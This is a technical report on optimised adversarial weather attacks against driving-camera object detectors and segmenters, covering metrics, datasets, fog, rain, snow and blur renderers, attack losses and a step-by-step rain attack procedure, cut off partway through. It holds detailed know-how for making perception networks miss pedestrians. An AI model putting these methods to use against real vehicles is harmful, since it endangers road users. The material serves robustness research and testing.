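# Adversarial weather attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation for driving

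## What an optimised weather attack on a driving camera is

An adversarial weather attack adds synthetic fog, rain, snow or blur to a camera image and adjusts the effect, e.g. the thickness of the fog or the slant of the rain, until a neural network misreads the scene. To a person, the image still looks like a street in bad weather. This report covers attacks on object detectors, which find cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and semantic segmenters, which label every pixel in the scene. Little research has studied weather attacks on these networks directly. *Distracting Downpour*, by Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, reviews eight earlier weather attacks. Three targeted object detection, and one of those also targeted instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. The other five targeted image classification, human pose estimation or steering. None of the eight targeted semantic segmentation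 of street scenes, so some of the evidence has to come from related tasks.

### What a detector and a segmenter return

A car's front camera captures an image of a street with a parked car, a cyclist and, further off, four pedestrians at a crossing. A detector returns a list of rectangles ("boxes"), each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It can fail by drawing no box around an object, drawing the box in the wrong place, attaching the wrong label, or giving the box too low a score, because driving software normally ignores boxes below some confidence threshold. A segmenter assigns one class, such as road, sky, person or car, to every pixel, so it can miss a pedestrian only by assigning the pedestrian's pixels to another class, such as road or building.

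Scoring in both cases starts from intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of a predicted and a true region divided by their combined area. If a pedestrian's true box measures 40 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Whether that counts as a correct detection depends on the benchmark. KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. This pedestrian would therefore count as detected, but a car with the same IoU would not.

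Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Let the four pedestrians be the whole test set, and let the detector return four pedestrian boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the third of which encloses a litter bin. Going down the list, precision runs 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and recall runs 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where each recall level takes the best precision available at that level or beyond. The first half of the recall axis has a precision of 1, the next quarter 0.75, and the last quarter 0, because no threshold brings back the fourth pedestrian:

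AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. With an AP of 0.85 for cars and 0.56 for cyclists, the mAP here would be 0.70.

Two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same overlap (IoU) rule. COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020), one of the few papers to test optimised weather directly on driving images, instead scores KITTI at a single IoU threshold of 0.7. This is stricter on pedestrians than KITTI's own rule.

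AP also depends only on how the boxes rank, so it can miss a loss of confidence caused by weather. If fog halved every confidence in the example above without moving any box, the ranking and the AP of 0.69 would stay the same. But a car that ignores everything below 0.5 would now find none of the four pedestrians, where before it found three. Recall at a fixed threshold would show this loss, but according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), work on weather-robust detectors usually reports AP or mAP without fixing the threshold that a deployed car would use.

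For segmenters the standard score is mIoU, the mean of the per-class IoU. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, count pixels over the whole test set and compute, for each class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pixels that the segmenter rightly gives to the class, FP the number it wrongly gives to it, and FN the number it should have given and did not. Say the pedestrians cover 1,000 pixels and the segmenter labels 800 pixels as "person", 600 of them rightly. Then TP is 600, FP is 200, FN is 400, and the IoU is 600/1,200 = 0.5. If road scores 0.98 and car 0.92, the mIoU over these three classes is 0.80.

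Cityscapes averages IoU over 19 classes, which dilutes the classes that matter most for safety. If a segmenter's IoU for "person" fell from 0.5 to zero, its mIoU would drop by 0.5/19, or about 2.6 percentage points, plus any loss from the classes wrongly assigned those pixels. Large objects also dominate within a class, since one nearby pedestrian of 20,000 pixels counts as much as a hundred distant ones of 200 pixels each. To correct for this, Cordts and colleagues added a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. When they coarsened the correct labels by a factor of two and scored the result as a prediction, plain IoU hardly changed, but the weighted score clearly dropped.

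### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Papers in this field use terms loosely, and a reader who takes "adversarial" at face value will compare largely unrelated numbers.

Real bad weather is usually called "adverse". Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) even use the term "domain adversity" in *ACDC* when explaining why they kept only the stretches of footage with intense fog, rain or snow, but nobody chose that weather to defeat a particular network.

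Random weather is synthetic weather that the experimenter samples at random or fixes in advance, without reference to any network's errors. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a segmentation benchmark for vision-language models, uses weather of this kind. Its light, moderate and heavy rain have 200, 700 and 1,000 groups of streaks, whichever model is under test. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also fits the definition. It records how well five detectors find a stop sign in a driving simulator as the weather changes according to a plan, regardless of the detectors' results. The word "adversarial" appears throughout the paper, but it refers to three objects that partly block the view of the sign.

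Optimised weather is synthetic weather with parameters chosen to make a given network fail. It is the only one of the three kinds that involves an attack in the technical sense. "Weather attack" here always means the procedure that produces optimised weather for one image and one target network.

Optimised weather also differs from the better-known adversarial noise. A norm-bounded attack may change every pixel freely, but only by a small fixed amount ε. For an image x with correct labels y, a network f, and a loss L that grows as the network's output gets worse, it looks for a noise pattern δ that solves

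maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

A weather attack puts a renderer R between the attacker and the pixels. The renderer takes the clear image and a set of weather parameters w, and returns a weathered image:

maximise L(f(R(x, w)), y) subject to w staying within a plausible range

The pixel changes can now be large, but each one has to be something the renderer can draw, such as a streak or a bank of fog. Zhai and colleagues make their rain visible on purpose and describe this as the complete opposite of imperceptible noise. To test whether the rain looks natural, they asked 30 students to rate 60 rainy images, ten from each of six sources, on a five-point scale. Their optimised rain scored about as well as rain from a physics-based renderer and better than the rain in four standard synthetic datasets. Ten images per source is a small sample, and the students judged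 only how the rain looked, which is a weaker test than asking whether such rain could fall.

Models that resist pixel noise do not reliably resist optimised weather, although the direct comparisons come from tasks other than detection and segmentation. Zhai and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained with adversarial noise. A standard noise attack succeeded against one of them 15.9% of the time, while optimised rain succeeded 65.7% of the time. Schmalfuss and colleagues studied optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. They found that methods that had done well against small pixel noise were particularly vulnerable to optimised weather.

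### An attacker, or a search for the worst weather

Papers often combine two interpretations of the threat. In one, an attacker wants the car to fail and either alters the digital image on its way from the camera to the network, or alters what reaches the sensor by spraying water in front of the camera or putting something on the lens. Zhai and colleagues tried the physical version by photographing a fixed scene, computing rain that would make a detector fail, and imitating that rain with a watering can. They set the amount of water by hand and the slant of the drops with an electric fan. The detector also failed on the sprayed scene, but they could not reproduce the brightness and smoothness of the computed streaks, and they give example images but no success rate.

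Someone who can already rewrite the camera's images could use norm-bounded noise, which a person would probably never notice, whereas a downpour on a dry day is hard to overlook. This weakens Zhai and colleagues' case for the digital version, which is that artificial noise may arouse suspicion and rain is a natural camouflage.

In the other reading there is no attacker, and the optimisation is a test to find the worst weather a car might meet before the car meets it. Zhai and colleagues also take this view when they write of simulating "potentially worst-case" rain, and they concede that nobody can steer natural rain. This reading seems more useful for driving, but it requires weather that could occur. An attack that tunes only the density and direction of the rain easily meets that requirement. The attack by Zhai and colleagues can adjust far more. At the density they settled on, 0.5% of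 the pixels, a KITTI image of about half a million pixels would hold some 2,500 drops, each with its own adjustable brightness. A storm might never produce that particular arrangement, even if it looks ordinary.

The two readings also require different access to the network. A white-box attack uses the target network's gradients, which give the direction to move each weather parameter to increase the error. A manufacturer testing its own detector can compute these, but an outsider would need a copy of the network. Without one, an outsider has two options. A transfer attack optimises the weather on a network the attacker does have, in the hope that it also defeats the target. A query-only attack submits images to the target, observes the outputs and adjusts the weather by trial and error, which suits someone who can run the system on a bench but not someone at the roadside. Zhai and colleagues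 tested white-box and transfer attacks. In their detection experiments, they attacked Faster R-CNN, which proposes candidate regions and then classifies them, and the transfer targets were all versions of the same design with different image-processing cores. Transfer to an unrelated detector is harder, and their driving results do not show whether it would work.

### The driving datasets

KITTI and Cityscapes, two of the standard datasets, contain almost no bad weather. KITTI's detection benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images with bounding boxes. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, lists five recording dates in September and October 2011 for KITTI's raw data, all from daytime drives in and around Karlsruhe, and mentions fog and rain only as plans for future recordings. Cityscapes covers 50 cities, mostly German, with fine pixel labels for 5,000 images and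 coarse ones for another 20,000. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. Any fog or downpour in a KITTI or Cityscapes result is therefore almost certainly synthetic.

In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) created Foggy Cityscapes by rendering synthetic fog onto clear Cityscapes images. The dataset has 20,550 foggy images, 550 of them with fine labels. The fog is random weather in the sense above because its thickness does not depend on any network. The researchers also collected Foggy Driving, a set of 101 photographs of real fog, to check against real conditions.

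BDD100K and ACDC contain real weather. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) provides 100,000 driving videos from American drivers, some in snow or rain, with weather tags, boxes for ten classes, and pixel labels for 10,000 images. It is a good source of real weather for detectors but a poor one for segmenters, because Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 23 foggy and 213 rainy images among those with pixel labels, and they consider the labels of the bad-weather images unreliable. Their own ACDC has 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, about a thousand each for fog, rain, snow and night, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes.

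Researchers use synthetic weather instead of real weather mainly for control. A renderer leaves every car and pedestrian where it was, so the original labels still hold and researchers can score the same scene with and without the weather. Real recordings do not allow this. ACDC comes close by pairing each bad-weather image with a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint, but the traffic has moved between the two recordings.

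### The recovery fraction

Such matched scores make it possible to compare defences. A defence may remove the weather from the image before the network sees it, or train the network on weathered images. Either way one wants to know how much of the damage it repairs, and the recovery fraction expresses this as

recovery fraction = (defended score − attacked score) / (clear score − attacked score)

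In a hypothetical example, if a detector has an mAP of 70 in clear weather, 20 under attack, and 45 under attack with the defence, the fraction is (45 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the defence had no effect, and a negative value means it made performance worse.

The fraction is meaningful only when all three scores come from the same type of network and the same test set. If the defended score of 45 came from a newer and stronger detector, the formula would still give 0.5, even though part of the score would be due to the better detector rather than the defence. An easier set of test images would distort the fraction in the same way. The fraction also depends on which weather the defended network is tested on, since weather optimised against the undefended network is an easier test than weather optimised afresh against the defence. Because the clear score belongs to the undefended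 network, the fraction does not show whether the defence reduces accuracy in clear weather.

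## How fog, rain, snow and blur become adjustable parameters

A weather attack can only find failures caused by weather its renderer can draw, so the choice of renderer limits what the attack can find. Computer graphics has long produced convincing rain and snow, but attackers cannot use most of these methods directly. The attack has to calculate how the network's error would change if one raindrop moved or one patch of fog thickened, which requires every step from weather parameter to pixel to be differentiable. Schmalfuss and colleagues reviewed eight renderers of realistic weather and found that none met this requirement. Attack designers have therefore built their own renderers, which are usually simpler, and most of these have problems with street scenes.

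### Fog

The usual starting point is the atmospheric scattering model. For each pixel,

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the scattering coefficient β sets how fast that share falls with distance. Fog also scatters daylight into the camera, and A is the brightness of this extra light. For example, suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fog has A = 0.9 and β = 0.02 per metre. At 20 metres, t is 0.67 and the coat appears at 0.43. At 100 metres, t is 0.14 and the coat appears at 0.81, close to the fog's brightness of 0.9.

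The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) estimates it with MiDaS, a network that predicts a depth map from a single image. MiDaS gives only relative depth, so a value of β in this attack cannot be converted to a visibility in metres.

The attack adjusts A and β in ten steps of 0.01, so A, which starts at 0.9, stays between 0.8 and 1.0, and β, which starts at 0.1, stays between 0 and 0.2. In the uniform version, each has a single value for the whole image. In the non-uniform version, every pixel has its own A and β, and a Gaussian filter smooths both maps, which would otherwise look something like noise. A is the same in all three colour channels, which rules out coloured fog. At the extremes, the non-uniform version could clear the fog from one part of the image and double it in another.

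The attack works much better when the fog can vary across the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, uniform fog fooled the targeted classifiers on 3 to 9% of images, while non-uniform fog fooled them on more than 96%.

The non-uniform version gets the geometry of fog wrong in street scenes. A real fog bank ten metres ahead of the camera dims a parked car behind it and the houses visible just above the car's roof by the same factor. AdvHaze instead sets β for each pixel and multiplies it by the full depth there, so a locally raised β dims the houses much more than the car, as if the bank stretched all the way back to them. Errors in the depth map add to this. If MiDaS merges a distant pedestrian with the wall behind, the pedestrian gets as much fog as the wall. Gao and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results do not show how much either problem matters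 in traffic.

A fog attack from April 2026 does without depth altogether. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attack classifiers of satellite and aerial images with a mask of Perlin noise, a standard way of drawing clouds and smoke in computer graphics. The renderer lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a random direction vector. To get the value at a pixel, it multiplies the vector at each of the four surrounding grid points with the offset from that point to the pixel (a dot product), and blends the four results with the smooth curve 6u⁵ − 15u⁴ + 10u³, where u is the pixel's position between two grid points. One such layer looks too regular, so the renderer adds up six, each with twice the frequency and half the strength of the one before. The sum is a cloudy mask C with values between 0 and 1. With the settings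 that Zhuang and colleagues chose, the foggy image is

I = 0.4·J + 0.6·(0.8·C + 0.2)

This is the scattering model with t fixed at 0.4 for every pixel and a fog brightness that varies between 0.2 and 1.0. A constant t is reasonable for satellite images, where all the ground is about equally far away, but on a street it would fade a car at five metres as much as one at a hundred. The mask can also darken bright objects, which daytime fog rarely does. For example, where C is zero, the brightness of a white van drops from 0.9 to 0.48.

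Zhuang and colleagues chose a blending strength of 0.6 because unoptimised fog up to that strength left most classifiers with over 90% of their clear-image accuracy. They set no explicit norm bound on pixel changes, but the step size implies one. The optimiser changes C by 1/255 per step for 20 steps, and the blend scales this down to at most about 10/255 in the final image, ignoring a slight blurring of the mask after each step. The noise attacks in AdvHaze's comparison had the same limit. The result seems closer to random fog with faint, smoothed noise on top than to fog shaped by the optimiser.

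### Rain streaks

A raindrop moves during the exposure of a photograph and so appears as a streak. Zhai and colleagues imitate this directly. Their generator first makes a black image of the same size as the photograph and scatters bright dots over it, with values drawn evenly between 0.7 and 1.0. It then shifts the dots along one direction in N equal steps, which stand for successive moments of the exposure. A spatial transformer, a network layer that moves image content in a differentiable way, carries out the shifts. Next, the generator adds up the shifted copies with a separate weight for each. Every dot p has its own set of weights, called its kernel, so that its streak is

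R_p = Σ_i k_p,i · (dot p shifted by i·θ/N)

where θ is the total shift and k_p,i the weight of copy i. Finally, the generator adds all the streaks to the clear photograph.

The attack can adjust the dots to change how dense the rain is, θ to change the direction and length of the streaks, and the kernels to change how bright each streak is and how smoothly it fades. To keep the rain plausible, dots may cover at most 0.5% of the pixels, θ may not exceed 0.2, and no kernel weight may exceed 0.3. If θ is a fraction of the image size, as in a blur attack by several of the same researchers, a streak can run across a fifth of the image. With a weight of 0.3, a single copy of a dot brightens a pixel by at most about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but overlapping copies can add up to more.

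Zhai and colleagues chose these values at the point where looser ones stopped adding much to the success rate. Raising the density from 0.001 to 0.005 lifted the success rate from 81.5% to 98.6%, while raising it further to 0.02 added only 1.3 points and made the rain look worse. The other two limits showed a similar pattern. However, the researchers ran all these trials on image classifiers and then used the same values for detection. A limit that produces natural-looking rain in a photograph of one large object may not do so in a wide street scene with cars at many distances.

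The generator does not model distance, so all of its rain falls in front of everything, and a streak in front of a distant van can be as long and bright as one in front of a nearby car. It also leaves out distant rain, which looks like a grey veil rather than streaks. All streaks share one θ, but from a moving car, drops seem to fan out from the point the car is heading for, and a single shift cannot produce that pattern. Adding streaks to the image can only brighten it, so they do not show the scene refracted through the water, and the generator ignores scene lighting. Zhai and colleagues justify this by assuming the streaks are too thin for reflection and refraction to matter. They concede that rain from a physics-based renderer looks more realistic than theirs, and attribute this partly to the renderer's use of scene lighting.

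### Rain, snow and dirt from a trained generator

*Scale-free and Task-agnostic Attack* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network that has learned what rain or snow looks like. Its patch-quilting generator builds a weather pattern from square patches, so it can fill an image of any size. This matters for driving because Cityscapes images are much larger than most image generators produce.

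Three networks generate the pattern in patches. The first generates patches at every other position in every other row. The second fills the gaps within those rows, taking the patches to the left and right as input so that the edges match. The third fills the empty rows, taking into account the patches above and below. For each patch, the network receives a latent code, a short list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, which determines what the patch will look like. During training, another network learns to distinguish generated patterns from real examples, and the generators learn to produce patterns that it misclassifies. This network also receives crops that cut across the joins, which penalises visible seams.

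Gao and colleagues trained one such generator for each of four effects, using 2,000 examples per effect. They took the snowflakes from an existing snow dataset and generated the rain streaks with a physical model. For lens dirt, they put 30 to 60 white points on a dark image and blurred them. They made all 2,000 raindrop patterns by using a texture program to vary a single picture from the internet, so the patterns can hardly represent the range of drops on real windscreens, however natural they look.

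The attack keeps the generator fixed and changes only the latent codes, over 300 steps by default. For snow, drops and dirt, it multiplies the pattern by a strength factor γ and adds it to the image. For rain streaks, it blends the pattern with the scene according to depth. Schmalfuss and colleagues list this attack among those that ignore scene geometry, which is not quite right for the rain streaks. The method has no explicit limit to keep the result natural and relies on the generator having learned to produce only weather-like patterns. But over 300 steps a code can move far from the values seen in training, because nothing in the update rule keeps it close to them.

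The added snow has the same weakness as Zhai and colleagues' rain, since a flake drawn over a nearby car can look as if it were fifty metres away. This approach suits drops and dirt on the lens better, because they lie in front of the whole scene and need no depth map. The generated drops and dirt are still optically wrong because they only add brightness, whereas a real drop shows a small, distorted image of the street and real dirt blocks light. Even so, this is one of the few renderers that researchers have used on a driving dataset, with both a detector and an instance segmenter.

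### Snow as particles in a 3D scene

Schmalfuss and colleagues' renderer gives each snowflake a position in space, because flakes that jumped randomly between frames would be an unfair test of optical flow. By default, 3,000 flakes start at random positions within the camera's view. The renderer assigns each one a small greyscale picture of a flake, chosen at random and rotated. It then shrinks the picture in proportion to the flake's distance, sets its transparency according to depth, and blurs it to imitate an out-of-focus lens.

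The renderer draws the flakes by projecting their positions in space into the first frame. For the second frame, it updates each position for the flake's fall and the camera's movement, then projects it again. A near flake therefore crosses more of the image than a distant one. The renderer also applies motion blur in space, replacing each flake with K copies spaced evenly along its path, each with 1/K of the opacity.

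A flake behind a car must not show. The visibility of a flake at depth d_flake, where the scene has depth D, is

V = 1 / (1 + exp(s·(d_flake − D)))

which is close to 1 for flakes in front of the surface and close to 0 for those behind it. A plain yes-or-no test would have no useful gradient, so the formula makes the change gradual, and the number s sets how sharp it is. Schmalfuss and colleagues use s = 250 to draw images and s = 30 to compute gradients. A flake 0.1 depth units behind a surface is then invisible in the picture but still has a visibility of about 5% in the gradient computation, enough for the optimiser to notice that moving it forward would have an effect.

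The renderer adds a flake's colour to the image by additive blending, which brightens the pixel as a spark would, or by alpha blending, which covers part of the background with that colour. The same program can also produce rain and fog by changing the number, size, colour and motion blur of the particles. It renders fog as large, soft particles, without using the scattering formula.

The attack can shift each flake before and after its fall and change its colour and transparency. The flake's starting position, basic motion and picture stay fixed. If colour counts as one number, the attack adjusts eight numbers per flake, or 24,000 for the default snow. A change of variables keeps colour and transparency within their valid ranges. The shifts are limited only by a penalty, which grows with the square of the shift and shrinks with the flake's distance, because a distant flake can move further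 without changing the image much. Schmalfuss and colleagues show examples in which the flakes hardly moved from their random positions, and they consider the optimised snow indistinguishable from random snow. They did not test this with viewers, whereas Zhai and colleagues did for rain.

All this requires a depth map, the camera's position for both frames, and the camera's projection matrix. Schmalfuss and colleagues ran most of their experiments on an animated film that supplies exact values for these. For KITTI, they had to fill gaps in the depth maps by interpolation and estimate the camera's movement from the rigid parts of the scene. The added weather, such as heavy snow, also looked out of place on KITTI's often sunny streets. Relative to the other effects, fog disturbed the optical flow networks more on KITTI than on the film. Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute this mainly to the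 greater depth of street scenes and the smaller number of objects close to the camera.

### Motion blur

Blur is not weather in the strict sense, but it comes with driving in poor light, when cameras need longer exposures. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with kernels. Every pixel of the blurred image is a weighted average of pixels in the clear one:

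I_p = Σ_q k_pq · J_q, with Σ_q k_pq = 1

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Using the same bell-shaped weights at every pixel gives Gaussian blur, while disc-shaped weights give the blur of an out-of-focus lens. If the attacker can set the weights separately for each pixel, the attack becomes very strong, but the image looks noisy instead of blurred.

Their main attack, ABBA, therefore ties the weights to motion. A saliency network, which picks out the most eye-catching object, divides the image into object and background. The attack shifts each region by its own amount in N small steps and averages the shifted copies. Zhai and colleagues' rain generator uses the same construction, but on a field of dots instead of a photograph. All pixels in a region share the same weights. The optimiser can change the two shifts and the weights, but no shift may exceed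 0.4 of the image size and no kernel may have more than 15 non-zero weights. The unshifted copy always gets the largest weight. This matters for a detector because it keeps the sharpest trace of a car inside its labelled box even though the car smears beyond it.

Guo and colleagues set these limits for photographs about 300 pixels wide. A KITTI image is about 1,240 pixels wide, so a shift at the limit would span some 500 pixels, and 15 copies would lie more than 30 pixels apart and look like a row of ghost images. A KITTI version would need either a much smaller maximum shift or many more copies. The attack also allows only one moving region and one background, while a street has several objects that move at different speeds. Cutting out the object leaves a hole in the background, so when the two move apart, the formula adds nothing in the gap and produces a dark fringe. Where they overlap,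 it adds both.

For camera motion, Guo and colleagues use a stricter variant in which object and background share a single shift and all weights are equal. Equal weights match a real camera, which collects light evenly while its shutter is open. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that optimised weights may not exist in the real world. Converting the computed shift into a camera movement requires the object's depth and the camera's internal parameters. They tried this on 70 cars in AirSim, a driving and flight simulator, by moving the virtual camera along the computed path and averaging the pictures it took. The blur from the camera movement fooled the targeted classifier in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the computed blur.

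A shared shift is correct only for objects at one distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts a car at 5 metres by 14 pixels and a car at 50 metres by 1.4. The car carrying the camera also mostly moves forwards, which blurs the image outwards from the point the car is heading towards. Neither variant can produce this blur.

### Diffusion models

All the renderers so far have parameters with some fixed role, even if the latent codes of the patch-quilting generator are hard to interpret. Diffusion models drop this idea. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image matching a text prompt remains. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, use one to surround a car with an environment in which a detector fails. They first cut out the car with a segmentation network. A version of Stable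 Diffusion then repaints everything else to fit a prompt that may ask for fog, rain, snow, glare or night. At each denoising step, the program nudges the noise in the direction that increases the detector's loss:

new noise = noise + α · (gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the noise)

where α is the step size. No number in this process stands for the density of fog or the slant of rain. The prompt names the weather, the noise decides the details, and naturalness depends on the model's training plus a second prompt listing things to avoid, such as cartoons and low resolution. Nor does the push towards failure seem especially strong, since 6.58% of the generated images made the detector fail.

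The main flaw of this method as a weather test is that it leaves the car's pixels unchanged. Zarei and colleagues do this deliberately, so that any error must come from the surroundings. But real fog also lies between the camera and the car, so no camera would record a perfectly clear car in a foggy landscape. The model also replaces the road, the buildings and any other road users, so labels for anything but the chosen car no longer hold. A failure might be due to the fog, the new background or one of the artefacts that Zarei and colleagues report, such as uneven road markings and unnatural objects, whereas raising β on a fixed scene changes only the fog.

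### The renderers compared

The table lists what each attack can adjust and what its renderer knows about the scene.

| Renderer | Free parameters | Use of depth | Consistency over time | How gradients reach the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, Gao and colleagues | A and β, per image or per pixel | Yes, estimated from the image | None | Through the scattering formula |
| Fog for aerial images, Zhuang and colleagues | One mask value per pixel | None | None | Through the blend of mask and image |
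| Rain, Zhai and colleagues | Dots, one shared shift, one kernel per dot | None | None | Through a spatial transformer |
| Rain, snow, drops and dirt, Gao and colleagues | One latent code per patch | Rain streaks only | None | Through the fixed generator |
| Snow, rain and fog, Schmalfuss and colleagues | Position shifts, colour and transparency per particle | Yes, from a depth map | Two frames | Through interpolation and gradual occlusion |
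| Motion blur, Guo and colleagues | Two shifts, one kernel per region | Only to move a real camera | Within one exposure | Through a spatial transformer |
| Diffusion, Zarei and colleagues | Starting noise | None explicit | Video made afterwards from one image | Through the denoising steps |

All seven renderers are differentiable in the parameters they adjust, but they differ in how they handle depth and time. A driving system usually tracks objects over many frames, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may recover in the next. Optimising weather for a single image does not show whether the failure would last. Zarei and colleagues come closest to testing this. They used a separate model to turn failure images into short videos and found that the detection failures persisted, but that model generated the later frames to resemble the first.

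KITTI's laser scans and Cityscapes' stereo image pairs can both supply the depth that a better rain or snow renderer needs, so lack of data is not the obstacle for these driving datasets. Schmalfuss and colleagues have already drawn snow and rain on KITTI in this way, though only to test optical flow.

Only the diffusion model renders the shine of a wet road, the spray behind lorries, the snow that settles on lane markings and parked cars, and the lights that drivers switch on in bad weather. The formulas and particle systems add weather to the air or the lens but leave every surface dry, so no setting of their parameters can produce a failure caused by a reflection on wet asphalt.

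## How the weather is optimised against a detector or a segmenter

An attack on a classifier targets a single probability. For a photograph of a van, this is the probability p that the classifier gives to "van", and the attack changes the weather to raise the loss, −log p. Zhai and colleagues do this in 20 steps. Each step renders rain from the current dots, shift and kernels, computes the loss, and adjusts all three parameters in the direction that raises it. The attack returns the rainy image with the highest loss of the 20, which may not be the last.

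A street scene has no such single number, because a detector has to find the van, the cyclist and each pedestrian separately, and a segmenter has to label nearly half a million pixels in a KITTI image. Rain that hides the van may leave the pedestrians visible, so the attack needs a rule for combining many errors into one objective.

### One loss for many targets

The basic rule comes from work on pixel noise. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It treats every pixel of a segmentation, or every proposal (candidate box) of a detector, as a separate target. Each target n has a correct class l and gets a wrong class l′, which DAG chooses by shuffling the list of classes at random for each image. All car pixels might have to become "sky", for example. The attack then minimises

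L = Σ_n [ f_l(x, n) − f_l′(x, n) ]

where f_c(x, n) is the network's raw score for class c at target n. The sum falls when a correct class loses score or the chosen wrong class gains it.

At each step, DAG adds up the gradients of only the targets that the network still classifies correctly. It scales the sum so that no pixel changes by more than 0.5 on the 0–255 brightness scale in that step, then adds it to the image. It stops when no correctly classified targets remain, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection.

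Detection is harder to attack because an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, and the detector generates new proposals whenever the image changes. An attack that defeats every proposal for the clear image may therefore have to defeat new ones for the altered image. Xie and colleagues raised the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image by loosening the filter that removes overlapping ones, so that any new proposal would probably lie close to one the attack had already defeated. Heavy rain or fog changes an image much more than faint noise does, so a weather attack probably needs this precaution even more.

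On everyday photographs, DAG cut the mIoU of one segmenter from 65.5% to 4.1% and the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 69.1% to 5.9%. When Xie and colleagues randomly permuted DAG's noise, the detector still scored 68.7%. Random weather of equal strength can serve as the same kind of control for a weather attack.

### Which of the detector's outputs to attack

DAG attacks class scores, but a detector also decides whether a candidate region contains anything at all and where exactly the box should go. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attack these two decisions at the proposal stage. Their method, RAP, minimises the sum of two losses:

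label loss = Σ_j z_j · log(s_j)

shape loss = Σ_j z_j · [(Δx_j − τ)² + (Δy_j − τ)² + (Δw_j − τ)² + (Δh_j − τ)²]

Here s_j is the network's confidence that proposal j contains an object, and the four Δ values are the network's corrections to the proposal's position and size. The switch z_j is 1 for proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and have a confidence above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Minimising the label loss pushes the confidences towards zero, and minimising the shape loss pushes the corrections towards an unrealistically large value, τ = 100,000.

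With a τ that large, the shape loss should dominate, because its gradient with respect to each correction is about 200,000 in size, while the gradient of the label loss with respect to a confidence is below 2.5. As printed, RAP is mainly an attack on box positions. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) combines the two goals by multiplying the box term by the proposal's confidence, so the loss falls when either the proposal moves or its confidence drops.

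YOLO detectors have no separate proposal stage. Each candidate has a box, class probabilities and an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses these outputs to build three noise attacks. The vanishing attack sets the desired output to an empty list. This removes the position and class terms from the loss, and the rest of the loss pushes every objectness score towards zero. The fabrication attack fills the image with false boxes. The mislabelling attack keeps the correct boxes and changes their labels.

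Mean average precision hardly distinguishes these failures, although their effects on the road are very different. For one YOLOv3 detector, it fell from 83.4% to 0.3% under the vanishing attack, 1.4% under fabrication, and 1.7% or 4.6% under mislabelling, depending on how the attack chose the wrong label. The car has no reason to brake for a pedestrian it fails to detect, and it may brake unnecessarily for a false one. If it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, it still detects an obstacle. A displaced box can be milder still. If the detector draws a 40-pixel-wide pedestrian box 14 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.48 and KITTI counts the pedestrian as missed, although the box still shows roughly where the person is.

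Suppression seems the natural goal for a weather test because a missed pedestrian is the most dangerous of these errors and fog lowers contrast everywhere. To make the model mistake a pedestrian for one particular other class, the weather would have to add the features of that class, and a renderer with a few settings can hardly draw them.

### The rain attack on detectors, step by step

Zhai and colleagues allow any of these outputs as a target. Their procedure for detectors, Algorithm 2, runs as follows:

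1. Start with random dots, a shift θ and one kernel per dot. Set a running total L_sum to zero and the best total so far, L_min, to infinity.
2. Render a layer of rain from the current values.
3. Add the rain to the clear photograph.
4. For each type of target j, such as confidences or box positions, run the detector on the rainy image. Compute the loss L_j and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
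5. Keep only the sign of that gradient at each pixel, pass it back through the renderer, and move the dots, θ and the kernels one step in the direction meant to lower L_j.
6. Add L_j to L_sum.
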